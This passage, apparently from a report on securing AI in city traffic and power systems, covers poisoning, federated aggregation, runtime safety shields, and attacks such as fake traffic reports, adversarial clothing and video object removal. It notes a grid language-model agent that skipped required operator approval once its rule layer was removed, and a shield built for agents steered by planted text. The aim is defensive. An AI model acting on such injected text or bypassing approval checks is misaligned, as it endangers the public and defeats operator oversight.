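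Zhang then trained the models on the false jams, which reduced the error in all 15 combinations, though sometimes only slightly. The protection weakened when the attacker falsified sensors further from the target than in training, which raised one model's error from 13.7 to 34.8 miles per hour.

On a San Francisco Bay Area motorway, traffic was flowing at 68 mph, but falsified sensors reported about 59. The undefended model predicted a jam at 31 mph. The model trained on this attack still predicted 54 mph, enough to add 26% to the estimated travel time and send drivers another way. Road sensors normally report some mild slowdowns, so a model that learned to ignore them would also miss real congestion. Zhang got a better forecast, 60 mph, by adding a second model that flags readings inconsistent with those from neighbouring roads.

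Retraining is also expensive for large forecasting models, and impossible for a utility that buys a closed one. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repairs the forecaster's inputs without changing the forecaster. When the detector flags a series of readings, a program finds a similar series from the same customer's past and uses it to set how much sudden fluctuation to smooth out. Detection and repair together take about 8 milliseconds.

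The repair reduced the distortion in the readings by between 35% and 83%. On one dataset, however, the repaired readings were less accurate than a flat line at the customer's average demand (they scored 1.58 on the researchers' scale, where the flat line would score 1). The forecasts still improved, with one model's error halving and another's falling by about 10%. Repair worked worst in rare events, when the customer's history contained nothing similar and a utility often most needs a good forecast.

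An attacker can also adapt. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), written for a task force of the engineering association IEEE, concludes that hardening a model once is "generally insufficient" for long-term protection. It mainly covers AI that looks for false grid measurements, but its reasoning applies more widely. A grid model runs for years, so an attacker has plenty of time to study it and design inputs that target its particular defence. The report recommends running several models with different weaknesses and changing them regularly. A city that chooses hardening would therefore have to pay for it repeatedly, on equipment that it may rarely update now.

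Forecast error is also an imperfect measure of harm. Kortmann and Cramer falsified the price forecasts of simulated factories that shift production to cheaper hours. When the changes were small enough for a person to overlook, the factories kept about 90% of the savings from shifting. The size of the changes mattered less than their direction, since a forecast can be quite wrong and still rank the cheapest hours correctly. A utility that tests a hardened model should therefore measure the decisions that follow from its forecasts, such as how much battery power operators hold in reserve.

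### Poisoned training data and shared models

Adversarial training prepares a model for false inputs during use, but an attacker may also gain access to its training data. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) considers a standard demand-forecasting model trained on falsified load records. Inflated records can cost the utility a lot of money, and lowered ones make brownouts more likely.

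Poisoning is harder to catch in federated learning, where each site keeps its own records and sends the server only proposed changes to the shared model. The server therefore cannot check whether a site's data are genuine. *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning* (Rahman, Moriano and Khan, 2025) uses this method to forecast demand from smart meters without collecting households' consumption data.

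The server normally averages the proposed changes. Suppose five office buildings propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 20 to one parameter, and the last comes from a compromised controller. The mean is 4.8, far from what any honest building proposed, but the median is 1.0. Using the median for each parameter therefore removes the attacker's influence in this example, without the server needing to know which building was compromised.

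Methods of this kind are called robust aggregation. Another is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging and gives 1.03 in this example. Krum chooses the update closest to its neighbours. All of these methods rely on a majority of sites being honest. According to *KeTS* (2025), the trimmed mean can tolerate malicious sites up to just under half of the total. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis et al., 2025) notes that Krum also requires the maximum number of malicious sites to be known in advance. A city has no obvious way to know that number, particularly if one tampered update could compromise every controller from the same vendor.

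Robust aggregation also works poorly when honest sites differ widely. If five similar buildings propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers both submit 20, the median stays at 1.0. But a hospital, a school, a swimming pool, an office and a block of flats might honestly propose −4, −1, 2, 5 and 8, which have a median of 2. Two attackers who both submit 8 move it to 5, and neither stands out, because an honest building proposed the same value. Even without an attacker, taking the median may discard the value from an unusual building such as the hospital, and the shared model will then forecast that building's demand badly.

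Households differ in this way too. Rahman and colleagues found that uneven data across smart meters made federated forecasts less accurate, so they adapt the shared model to each meter. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the geometric median (a median taken over all the parameters together) is also less robust when the data are unbalanced. A city could combine updates only among similar buildings, but an attacker would need fewer sites to control a majority of a smaller group.

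Patient attackers can avoid looking like outliers. *XFED* (2026) describes PoisonedFL, an attack in which malicious sites push the model in a consistent direction over many rounds of training. They need only the shared model that the server sends to every site.

Privacy protection can make it harder to defend against poisoning. Sen and Dasgupta explain that individual updates can leak private data, so secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, hides each site's update and reveals only the combined result. A server that sees only a total can't simply take the median of the updates to limit the effect of poisoned ones. Operators who want both privacy and protection from poisoning need more elaborate cryptography, which may be too demanding for small devices.

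### Protecting the model on the device

A well-trained model is of little use if someone can open the roadside cabinet and replace it. The basic protection is a signed update, in which the vendor signs each new model with a secret key and the device checks the signature before installing it. Secure boot repeats this check whenever the device starts. A small program that nobody can alter verifies the next program, which verifies the one after it, and the chain can extend to the model file. Some devices also refuse older versions, even correctly signed ones, so that an attacker can't reinstall a model with a known flaw.

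Other protections need special hardware. A trusted platform module is a chip that stores keys and records which software the device has loaded. With remote attestation, the device uses that record to prove to a traffic centre that it is running approved software before it joins the network. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of the processor where the model can run without other programs reading or changing it. Many of the smallest controllers don't have this environment. Sen and Dasgupta note that these environments also slow the device down, and that attackers can still extract some secrets from them through side channels, such as patterns in power use or timing.

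A thief with the right equipment may be able to read a key stored in memory. A physically unclonable function avoids storing the key by deriving it from tiny manufacturing differences that even the chip's maker can't copy. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) reviews versions that use ordinary memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on slight mismatches between its transistors. The pattern is different on every chip and nearly the same each time a chip is powered on. If a device derives its decryption key from this pattern, a thief who copies the encrypted model onto another device can't run it.

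The pattern varies slightly because temperature, voltage and age can flip some of the bits. A traffic cabinet goes through hot summers and freezing winters and may stay in service for more than a decade, so the device needs error correction with a generous margin. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi also warn that a device with a genuine chip can still have tampered parts around it. They conclude from the literature that software protection alone is not enough for devices that attackers can physically reach.

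These measures show that a device is running the vendor's model, but the model may still be easy to deceive. An authentic traffic model will miscount if someone covers half the camera's view. Signatures also fail if an attacker takes over the vendor's signing system, since every device will then accept malicious updates. These measures also don't stop model extraction, which requires only queries.

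### Recording updates on a blockchain

Some researchers propose recording model updates on a blockchain, a shared record in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Building owners, vendors and the city would each keep a copy. Each site would post a fingerprint of every update it sends, and the server would post one for each new model. If a model later turned out to be poisoned, investigators could see who had contributed to it and which earlier version to restore.

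The ledger doesn't show whether an update is honest. In the example of the five office buildings, it would record that the fifth building submitted 20. The participants would agree on what the building sent and when, but they couldn't tell whether its meters were accurate or whether it trained on its real data. An entry also doesn't prove that a particular traffic controller is running the recorded model. Proving that requires attestation on the device itself.

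Participants in a shared ledger also need time to agree. Dutta, Eldeeb and Ho (2026), in *Blockchain and AI*, consider the energy-intensive method behind Bitcoin generally unsuitable for fast control systems. They prefer ledgers restricted to known members, some of which keep working if up to a third of the members are faulty or malicious. Even these should not be used in a control loop that has to react within milliseconds, but a delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a model that changes once a month.

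Dutta and colleagues find that real-world evidence for combining blockchain and AI is uneven and comes largely from prototypes. If a city already trusts one organisation to run the training server, a signed log with a backup elsewhere would provide most of a blockchain's benefits at lower cost. A blockchain makes more sense when several utilities share a model and none wants another to control the records.

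### What the EU AI Act requires

European Union law requires some of this hardening. The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management of road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component here is one that directly protects people, property or the infrastructure. A system that shuts down an overheating boiler could qualify, but a model that only helps a utility decide how much power to buy tomorrow probably would not, even though an attacker could do damage through it.

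Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must withstand errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans, and resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't require adversarial training or any other particular method, and it sets no value for *ε* or for an acceptable error under attack.

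The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this group of systems. Cities drawing up contracts should check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

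## The case for a physical safety check on every action

Even a hardened model gets some inputs wrong, and nobody can list those inputs in advance. The equipment's limits are much easier to list. A power line can carry only so much current, two crossing streams of traffic must never have a green light together, and boiler water must stay below a certain temperature. Supporters of a physical safety check therefore propose checking each command the AI sends to the equipment against these limits, instead of verifying the AI's reasoning.

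Like containment, the check works no matter what caused the dangerous command. A city can also replace its AI model without verifying the check again.

A physical check can also be less restrictive than containment. An operator who contains an AI has to judge each command by the damage it would do at the worst moment. If disconnecting a line would overload a neighbouring line at 6 p.m., the AI is never allowed to disconnect it. With a physical check, the AI could disconnect the line at 3 a.m., when the neighbouring line has spare capacity.

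### From backup controllers to safety shields

Engineers developed the simplex architecture, an early form of runtime assurance, in the 1990s to make software upgrades safer. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory with controllers from five vendors, and a manager who refused an improvement because the last change to the control program had shut the process down.

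A simplex system has an untrusted controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, and a trusted controller that is simpler but usually less efficient. A decision module forwards the untrusted controller's commands, but switches to the trusted controller when a command would be unsafe. In one demonstration, a computer kept a pole balanced while audience members put bugs into its control program. According to Sha and colleagues, the bugs could not make the balancing worse.

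In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, and a simple one checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

Physical commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. In Sha's scheme, the decision module rejects only commands that might make the system unstable, so a command doesn't have to be the right one to be accepted. Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex modern flight controller and a backup based on the older 747's. The modern controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle. The backup can also be a single fixed manoeuvre.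 *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling and then pulling up.

The basic rule is short. Let *x* be the current state of the equipment, *a* the proposed action, *f̂*(*x*, *a*) the state that a model predicts will follow, and *S* the set of safe states. The check permits *a* only if

*f̂*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*

An action can lead to a state that is safe but from which danger can no longer be avoided. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. To prevent this kind of failure, *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) restricts the system to recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep it safe indefinitely. Designers commonly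 shrink this set of states further to allow for how far the system could move before the next check. Working out which states are recoverable is still difficult, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this limits how good the switching rule can be.

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, the method behind the experimental traffic-signal controllers. Their safety shield is a program that engineers generate in advance from a set of safety rules and a rough model of the surroundings. It either gives the learned controller a list of safe actions or corrects the controller's choice, and it interferes only when an action could lead to a violation. The rules can also cover sequences of actions, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. A similar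 rule in a building could prevent an attacker from wearing out a chiller by repeatedly switching it on and off.

The check has to be out of the attacker's reach. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of simplex that puts the trusted controller and the decision module on a separate chip, so that an intruder who takes over the main processor can't alter them.

### Voltage, green lights and boilers

On a distribution feeder, a safety check can test whether voltage would stay within limits. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) studies requests to release solar power that an operator has been holding back. A request is safe if the voltage at every point on the feeder would stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, which is 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt supply.

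Suppose the highest voltage on the feeder is 1.03 times nominal. The check permits the request if the extra power would raise the voltage to 1.045, but rejects it if the voltage would reach 1.055, in which case the panels stay at their present output. The check needs a model of the feeder to predict the rise, and it also needs a reading of the present voltage, which an attacker may have falsified.

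Traffic signals already have a physical check. A conflict monitor, also called a malfunction management unit, is a separate device between the signal controller and the lamps. Technicians wire the permitted combinations of lights together on its circuit board. If the controller turns on two greens that have no wire between them, or shows a yellow that is too short, the monitor overrides it and sets the signals flashing. *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, part of the US manual on traffic signals, requires a conflict monitor circuit. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Flashing Operation* calls for flashing red in every direction after a malfunction.

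*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) shows how much the monitor limits an intruder. The researchers worked with a Michigan road agency that ran just under 100 signals and whose radio network had no encryption and used default passwords. They could change the lights at a real intersection on command, but the monitor would have prevented them from giving crossing traffic green lights at the same time.

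An intruder could still have turned every light red, cut the greens short or given their own car a green at every junction. An intruder could also exploit the monitor by commanding two conflicting greens, which makes the signals flash until a technician resets them at the cabinet. Ghena and colleagues point out that an intruder could disable intersections this way faster than technicians could reach them.

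The conflict monitor is unusually reliable because it only compares the signals the controller is sending to the lamps with a pattern wired into a board. It needs no predictive model, which could be wrong, and no one can rewire the board over a network.

Heating equipment responds more slowly, so its check has to predict further ahead. Suppose the water in a building's boiler must never exceed 95°C. The burner heats the water by up to 2°C a minute, the check runs once a minute, and hot metal warms the water by another 5°C after the burner stops. At 92°C the water is still within its limit, but it will reach 97°C even if the burner stops at once. The burner must therefore stop by the time the water reaches 90°C. Since another minute of heating can add 2°C, the check must let the AI run the burner for that minute only if the water is at 88°C or below.

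The same reasoning applies to pressure. Boilers also have a mechanical relief valve that opens at a set pressure regardless of software commands, much as a conflict monitor overrides a traffic signal controller.

### Testing each action on a digital twin

A circuit board can't encode every safe state of a power grid, because the effect of an action depends on conditions across the whole network. Operators can instead test the action on a digital twin. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) describes twins that follow the live grid and simulate corrective actions, so operators can choose the most effective one. Several recent designs put a twin between an AI and the equipment.

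*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a safety check, called a shield, to predict how heavily each proposed action would load every power line. Lines have load limits because current heats them and makes them expand. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) explains that a line may then hang so close to the ground that electric arcs endanger people below, and that a line melts if it gets hot enough. If an action would overload a line, the shield searches a short list of alternatives for the safe one that changes the fewest controls. This works only if the list contains a safe alternative.

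The design in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) tests each action twice. A quick calculation first estimates the flow on each line. A digital twin then simulates the grid's frequency, which must stay above the level at which customers automatically lose power. If the action fails either test, the conventional controller takes over. An attacker who keeps triggering rejections could therefore deprive the utility of the AI's benefits, but the utility would still have the control system it uses today.

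For language-model agents, the check can also cover procedure. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for transmission control rooms with a separate layer that enforces four safety rules, including operator approval for certain actions. The rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model carried out every action that required approval without getting it. Enforcement took 12 to 16 milliseconds. But operators can misjudge an action, so their approval doesn't replace a test of what the action would do to the grid.

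*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tests the physical effects of each command an AI agent proposes before the command can reach the power grid. It assumes that an attacker controls the text the agent reads and can make it propose any command in the correct format. The agent has no login for the equipment. Each command goes to a digital twin, which calculates the resulting power flows and checks that no part of the grid would be cut off, no line or generator would exceed its limit, and not too many customers would lose power. If the command fails, it does not reach the grid, and a human operator or a separately certified controller receives a list of the limits it would have broken.

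Rafy proves that no released command can break the programmed limits, as long as every command goes through the check, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the twin's predictions are exact. The first two conditions depend on containment, because the check is useless if an attacker can log in to the equipment directly.

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a small standard model of a grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. A program stood in for the language model and proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 simulated attacks. Checking only the commands' format let all 421 through, and a filter that looked for signs of planted instructions let through 210. TwinGridShield released none, and 95% of its checks took less than half a millisecond.

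That perfect score shows only that the program follows its own rule, because Rafy used the program's own grid model to decide which commands were unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe commands the twin accepted in a more realistic test, where it had wrong information about the grid.

| Size of the error | Load readings wrong by up to this much | Actual line ratings lower than the twin's by this much |
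|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the load readings were random and partly cancelled out, but the errors in the line ratings all made the grid look stronger than it was. If a line is rated at 100 MW in the twin but can carry only 80 MW, the check will accept a command that puts 90 MW on it. The tests also left out voltage limits and sequences of commands. An attacker might find a series of commands that each pass the check but together leave the grid with little spare capacity.

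Few language-model agents have such a check. Rafy lists four earlier grid agents that can carry out actions, and none is reported to run a fixed physical test before each action. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) finds limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring in all four fields it surveys, including power systems.

### What the check costs

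An operator who doesn't fully trust the twin can add a safety margin, but margins also block useful actions. Xia tested a voltage check on simulated solar requests. When its information was correct, the check approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Lowering the voltage limit by 0.5% made it reject 51% of the safe requests, and lowering it by 1% made it reject all of them. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so on an ordinary day a margin would block fewer safe requests. But a city that buys AI to fit more solar power onto an existing feeder will often operate close to the limit.

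Old equipment makes the twin harder to build, because the records may be wrong. Local grids carry power on three phases, and a utility may have recorded a household's solar panels on the wrong phase. Xia's basic voltage check approved 43% of unsafe requests when its records contained that mistake, and 24% when a line's impedance (its opposition to current) was 60% higher than recorded. A 0.5% margin reduced these figures to 13% and zero, but it also led to the rejected requests described above.

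Alshiekh and colleagues note that a shield needs only a rough model, as long as the model is conservative. A city could therefore start with wide safety margins and narrow them as crews survey the equipment. The surveying has to continue, because the twin needs an update whenever a crew replaces a transformer or moves a connection.

Some actions cause harm without breaking any physical limit. A signal controller could give one neighbourhood's side streets the shortest permitted green all day without triggering the conflict monitor. TwinGridShield limits how much demand an agent can disconnect in one action, but an agent could stay within that limit and cut off the same district every time. Shields can enforce rules that cover a period of time, so a city could add a fairness rule, such as a maximum wait at any approach, once officials agree on what counts as fair.

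A physical safety check is even less able to protect privacy. A program that uses electricity readings to work out when a family is away sends no command to any equipment, so there is no action to check. Rafy acknowledges that TwinGridShield doesn't protect confidential information or judge whether an operator's aim is legitimate. To protect privacy, a city still needs containment to limit which data the AI can read and where it can send them.

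## Does an attacker need to know the model? Traffic signals and roads

Traffic signals and road cameras take in information from people the city doesn't control. To mislead these systems, an attacker might need the model's parameters, a rough copy of the model, or only a way to send it false reports. The evidence so far suggests that false reports are enough to mislead signals that rely on reports from vehicles. Fooling a camera from the street usually requires knowing more about its model. Where false reports are enough, a city should secure the channel they arrive through before it pays to hide or retrain the model.

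A conflict monitor still prevents crossing traffic from getting green lights at the same time, so an attack on a signal's inputs mostly causes delays. Delays can also be dangerous, for example if an ambulance is stuck in the queue.

### How queues become a green light

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) attacks a typical learned controller. The controller runs a junction with four approaches, each with two signal-controlled lanes. Every 10 seconds it receives the number of vehicles queuing in each of the eight lanes and how long the one at the front has waited. All of this comes from vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) reports. A small neural network turns these 16 numbers into a score for each of eight permitted phases, and the controller picks the phase with the highest score. If this changes the lights, yellow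 takes up the first 3 of the next 10 seconds.

The network learns its scores by trial and error in a simulator. After each interval it receives

reward = (*W*₀ − *W*₁)/200 + (*Q*₀ − *Q*₁)/40

where *W* is the total waiting time of the vehicles at the front of the lanes, in seconds, and *Q* is the total number of vehicles queuing. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the interval. If the total wait falls from 120 to 60 seconds and the queues shrink from 24 to 16 vehicles, the reward is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Nobody programs the controller to favour long queues, but over 100,000 practice decisions it learns that serving them usually pays.

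The attacker exploits that lesson. Suppose four vehicles are waiting on the northern approach and nine on the eastern one, and the controller is about to give the eastern approach a green light. If someone adds ten fake vehicles to the northern queue, the controller will probably give the northern approach the green light instead, and the nine vehicles on the eastern approach will keep waiting.

### One car with valid credentials

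The idea is older than learned controllers. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG estimates when each connected vehicle will arrive and searches for the signal plan with the least total delay. It had reduced delay by 26.6% in tests at real intersections in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto.

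The attacker in the study used one car with valid credentials to send false positions and speeds. Roadside computers were too slow to plan far ahead, so I-SIG planned only two stages ahead by default. With such a short plan, one car reporting a late arrival could distort the signal timing for everyone. The attack increased total delay by as much as 68.1%, which left traffic worse off than without I-SIG.

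The attack did more damage when only some vehicles had radios. I-SIG then had to estimate where the others were, and it based each queue's length on the farthest connected vehicle that had stopped. One car falsely reporting that it had stopped far back could therefore add a line of nonexistent vehicles. The researchers simulated a real intersection, using an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted. With half the vehicles connected, the attack nearly tripled total delay. In one run, queues in the left-turn lanes spilled over and blocked the lanes beside them, and 22% of the vehicles caught in the jam took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

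These attackers knew I-SIG's code, which the government had published, so they could work out which false report would do the most harm before sending it. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) considered an attacker who has no access to the control logic and learns a substitute for it. Neither study settled whether an attacker needs a substitute at all.

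### An attacker who knows nothing

Saleh and colleagues tested this on a simulation of a real junction in Cologne, with traffic levels calibrated to the city. The attacker can add up to 10 or 20 fake vehicles to each of the two lanes on one approach. Real vehicles stay in the count, and the counts from the other three approaches are not tampered with. The table shows the average wait in seconds, in most cases over eight runs with different random traffic.

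| What the attacker knows and does | 10 fake vehicles per lane | 20 fake vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Knows nothing, adds a random number of vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Knows nothing, always reports the longest queue allowed | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Watches its own approach and the lights, learns an imitation of the controller | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Watches all approaches, learns a better imitation | 16.7 | 26.7 |
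| Knows the controller's parameters, same limits on false reports | 17.0 | not reported |
| Knows the parameters, can falsify any reading in either direction | 56.4 | not reported |

The results for the two attackers who know the parameters come from a separate comparison over ten runs. In that comparison, the attacker with the simpler imitation reached 16.4 seconds.

The attacker builds the imitation by recording the queues on its own approach and the phase the controller chooses each time, then training a small network to predict the choice. The prediction is right 79% of the time, compared with 99% for an attacker who can watch every approach. Before each false report, a program searches in ten small steps for the queue length most likely to make the controller depart from its normal choice.

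Building an imitation of the controller gains the attacker almost nothing. An attacker who can only add vehicles to one approach does the most damage by adding as many as possible, and can work that out without the controller's parameters. Random additions do less damage because they often fall well short of the limit. The imitation does let the attacker choose between causing general delay and getting more green time, and an attacker using it falsifies 77% of reports instead of all of them. Differences of a second or two between the attackers mean little. In a formal test over 16 runs, Saleh and colleagues couldn't confirm that the two imitations were equivalent to within 2 seconds.

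The attack delays other drivers far more than it helps the attacker. With ten fake vehicles per lane, the wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The attacker's approach had a green light 66% of the time, up from 46%.

Keeping the controller secret would therefore have been useless at this junction. Comparing the last two attackers in the table gives an even stronger reason to secure the channel. Both know the parameters, but the wait rises from 17 to 56 seconds when the attacker can falsify every reading. Saleh and colleagues didn't test a hardened controller, which would face the problem that Zhang found in traffic forecasting. If it learned to discount long queues, it would also neglect drivers who are really waiting.

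One simulated junction is weak evidence for a general rule. The controller had no road sensors of its own, and there were no neighbouring signals to absorb or spread the disruption. The controller was also unusually vulnerable. When the researchers trained five more in the same way and attacked them with the imitation, the average wait rose to 11.9 seconds, and none exceeded 13.3. The attack still worked when traffic changed, with waits of 10.8 seconds when demand was 20% lower and 17.4 seconds when it was 20% higher.

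The attack's difficulty also depends on how the city counts vehicles. If one device reports the queue for a whole approach, an attacker needs to compromise only that device. If the city counts individual cars, faking ten vehicles in each of two lanes could require 20 false identities. Chen and colleagues needed only one false identity because I-SIG estimated the rest of the queue.

### False traffic jams in navigation apps

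Navigation apps have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) describes a demonstration in which someone slowly dragged a cart full of phones running Google Maps along a street. The app registered the phones as heavy congestion and sent drivers elsewhere, and the demonstration required no knowledge of how Google calculates travel times.

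Eghtesad and colleagues prepare for a much better informed attacker, one who knows the road network and the location of every vehicle. The attacker changes the travel times that drivers receive, while a detector looks for unusual patterns. A training program improves the two in turn, each against a mix of the strategies its opponent has developed so far, until neither can improve much further. Because the training penalizes false alarms, the detector also learns to tolerate ordinary jams. In simulation, it did better than simpler detectors.

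In the simulation, a correct alarm ends the attack immediately. In practice, an app would have to ignore data from untrusted phones and use historical averages or trusted road sensors, which might miss a real accident. A city can't make this change itself because the data channel belongs to the app's operator. But it can limit its exposure by having an engineer review any signal changes based on the app's data, as with Green Light.

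### Fooling cameras and lidar

Researchers have used printed stickers for years to deceive sign-recognition models, usually ones they could examine. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried such attacks on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented in 2025). They used three published methods to make stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs, with two publicly available models standing in for the cars' own. They drove four recent car models from popular brands past the signs in a rooftop car park.

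In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack never worked. In the other two, both involving the same car's stop-sign detection, it worked in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the targets were mostly academic models.

One likely reason is that commercial systems keep detected signs in memory. In three of the four cars, a sign that was visible for one to three seconds stayed in memory for at least a minute after the researchers covered it, until the car had passed its position. Suppose a car has *n* separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *p*. An attack that hides a sign has to succeed every time, with probability *pⁿ*, while one that makes the car register a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once, with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With *p*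 = 0.5 and *n* = 5, these probabilities are 3% and 97%.

Knowing the model doesn't remove this obstacle. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% worked at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model. The road tests covered only hiding attacks, in bright sunshine at 5 mph, so they provide little evidence about displaying false signs, which should be easier. *The Spectrum Strikes Back (2026)* presents a newer method, an infrared display that cameras can see but people can't. To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, the display would also have to work every time the car had a chance to detect the sign.

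City cameras point down at the street from poles, which makes a printed pattern harder to use. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing for this angle and tested it with cameras mounted 3 and 5 metres high. The clothing hid the wearer from YOLO-v5, a common object detector, in 74.8% of cases.

The clothing worked much less well on detectors it wasn't designed for. Patterns made for detectors in the YOLO family succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which works differently. A pattern made for the old YOLO-v2 was also weaker against newer versions, with YOLO-v8 still finding 64% of pedestrians and YOLO-v12 finding 92%. Unlike the operator of the Cologne controller, a city therefore gains some protection by keeping its cameras' detector secret and up to date.

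Neither measure helps if the attacker can alter the video before it reaches the model. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an intruder has broken into the roadside computer or the video stream. The attack program finds each pedestrian or vehicle and covers it with an image of the same spot on the road from an earlier frame. On footage from an intersection in South Carolina, the program removed up to 97.59% of detections and took 0.07 to 0.17 seconds per frame. Several programs for spotting doctored images had trouble telling the altered frames from real ones.

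An attacker who removes a person from the camera's video doesn't need to know anything about the city's detector, because the person no longer appears in the picture it receives. The roadside unit could then send approaching cars a message that the crossing is clear. Preventing this requires containment, such as locking the cabinet and having the camera sign its video.

An attacker can target lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, without breaking into the system or knowing the model. *ATLAS (2026)*, a set of tests for lidar systems, covers attackers who stand beside the road and fire their own laser at a passing car. They can create thousands of false points per frame or remove real ones, and they need only the sensor's scan pattern, which is public. In experiments on real vehicles, *SLAMSpoof (2025)* shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical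 lane, with all three positioning methods tested. These attacks target lidar on vehicles, but a roadside lidar would probably be easier to aim at because it stays in one place.

### What the defences can stop

In North America, a credential system gives each connected vehicle short-lived certificates for signing its messages. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles (2026)*, this blocks senders without a certificate and can catch replayed messages. But a signature can't show that a message is true, so Chen and colleagues' attacker would have passed every check.

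Under privacy rules, each vehicle gets several pseudonyms so that nobody can follow it across the city, but a dishonest driver can use them to appear as several vehicles at once, which is known as a Sybil attack. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks (2026)* proposes that vehicles sign a record of their route, which roadside units can verify. This check could make it much harder to obtain the 20 false identities in the Cologne example.

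**Plausibility tests** reject reports that describe unlikely traffic. Saleh and colleagues suggest limiting how fast a reported queue can grow. If vehicles can join a lane at most once every 2 seconds, its queue can't grow by more than five in a 10-second interval, so ten new vehicles at once would set off an alarm. An attacker who knew the rule could add five, wait 10 seconds and add five more. Researchers often test such detectors on recorded examples of misbehaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data (2026)* uses fixed or random false positions, random speeds and delayed messages. These examples are useful for testing whether a detector catches faults and careless attackers, but an attacker who has studied the detector would send smoother data.

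**Cross-checks** compare vehicle reports with data from the city's own sensors. Chen and colleagues proposed using cameras or the loop detectors already buried at many stop lines. Shen, Wan and colleagues built a detector of this kind for I-SIG in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. Traffic cameras cover only about 100 metres, while radio messages can come from 300 metres away, so an attacker can claim a position outside the cameras' view.

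To check these distant vehicles, the detector uses a model of normal driving in which the gap to the vehicle ahead is

gap = speed × reaction time + stopping distance

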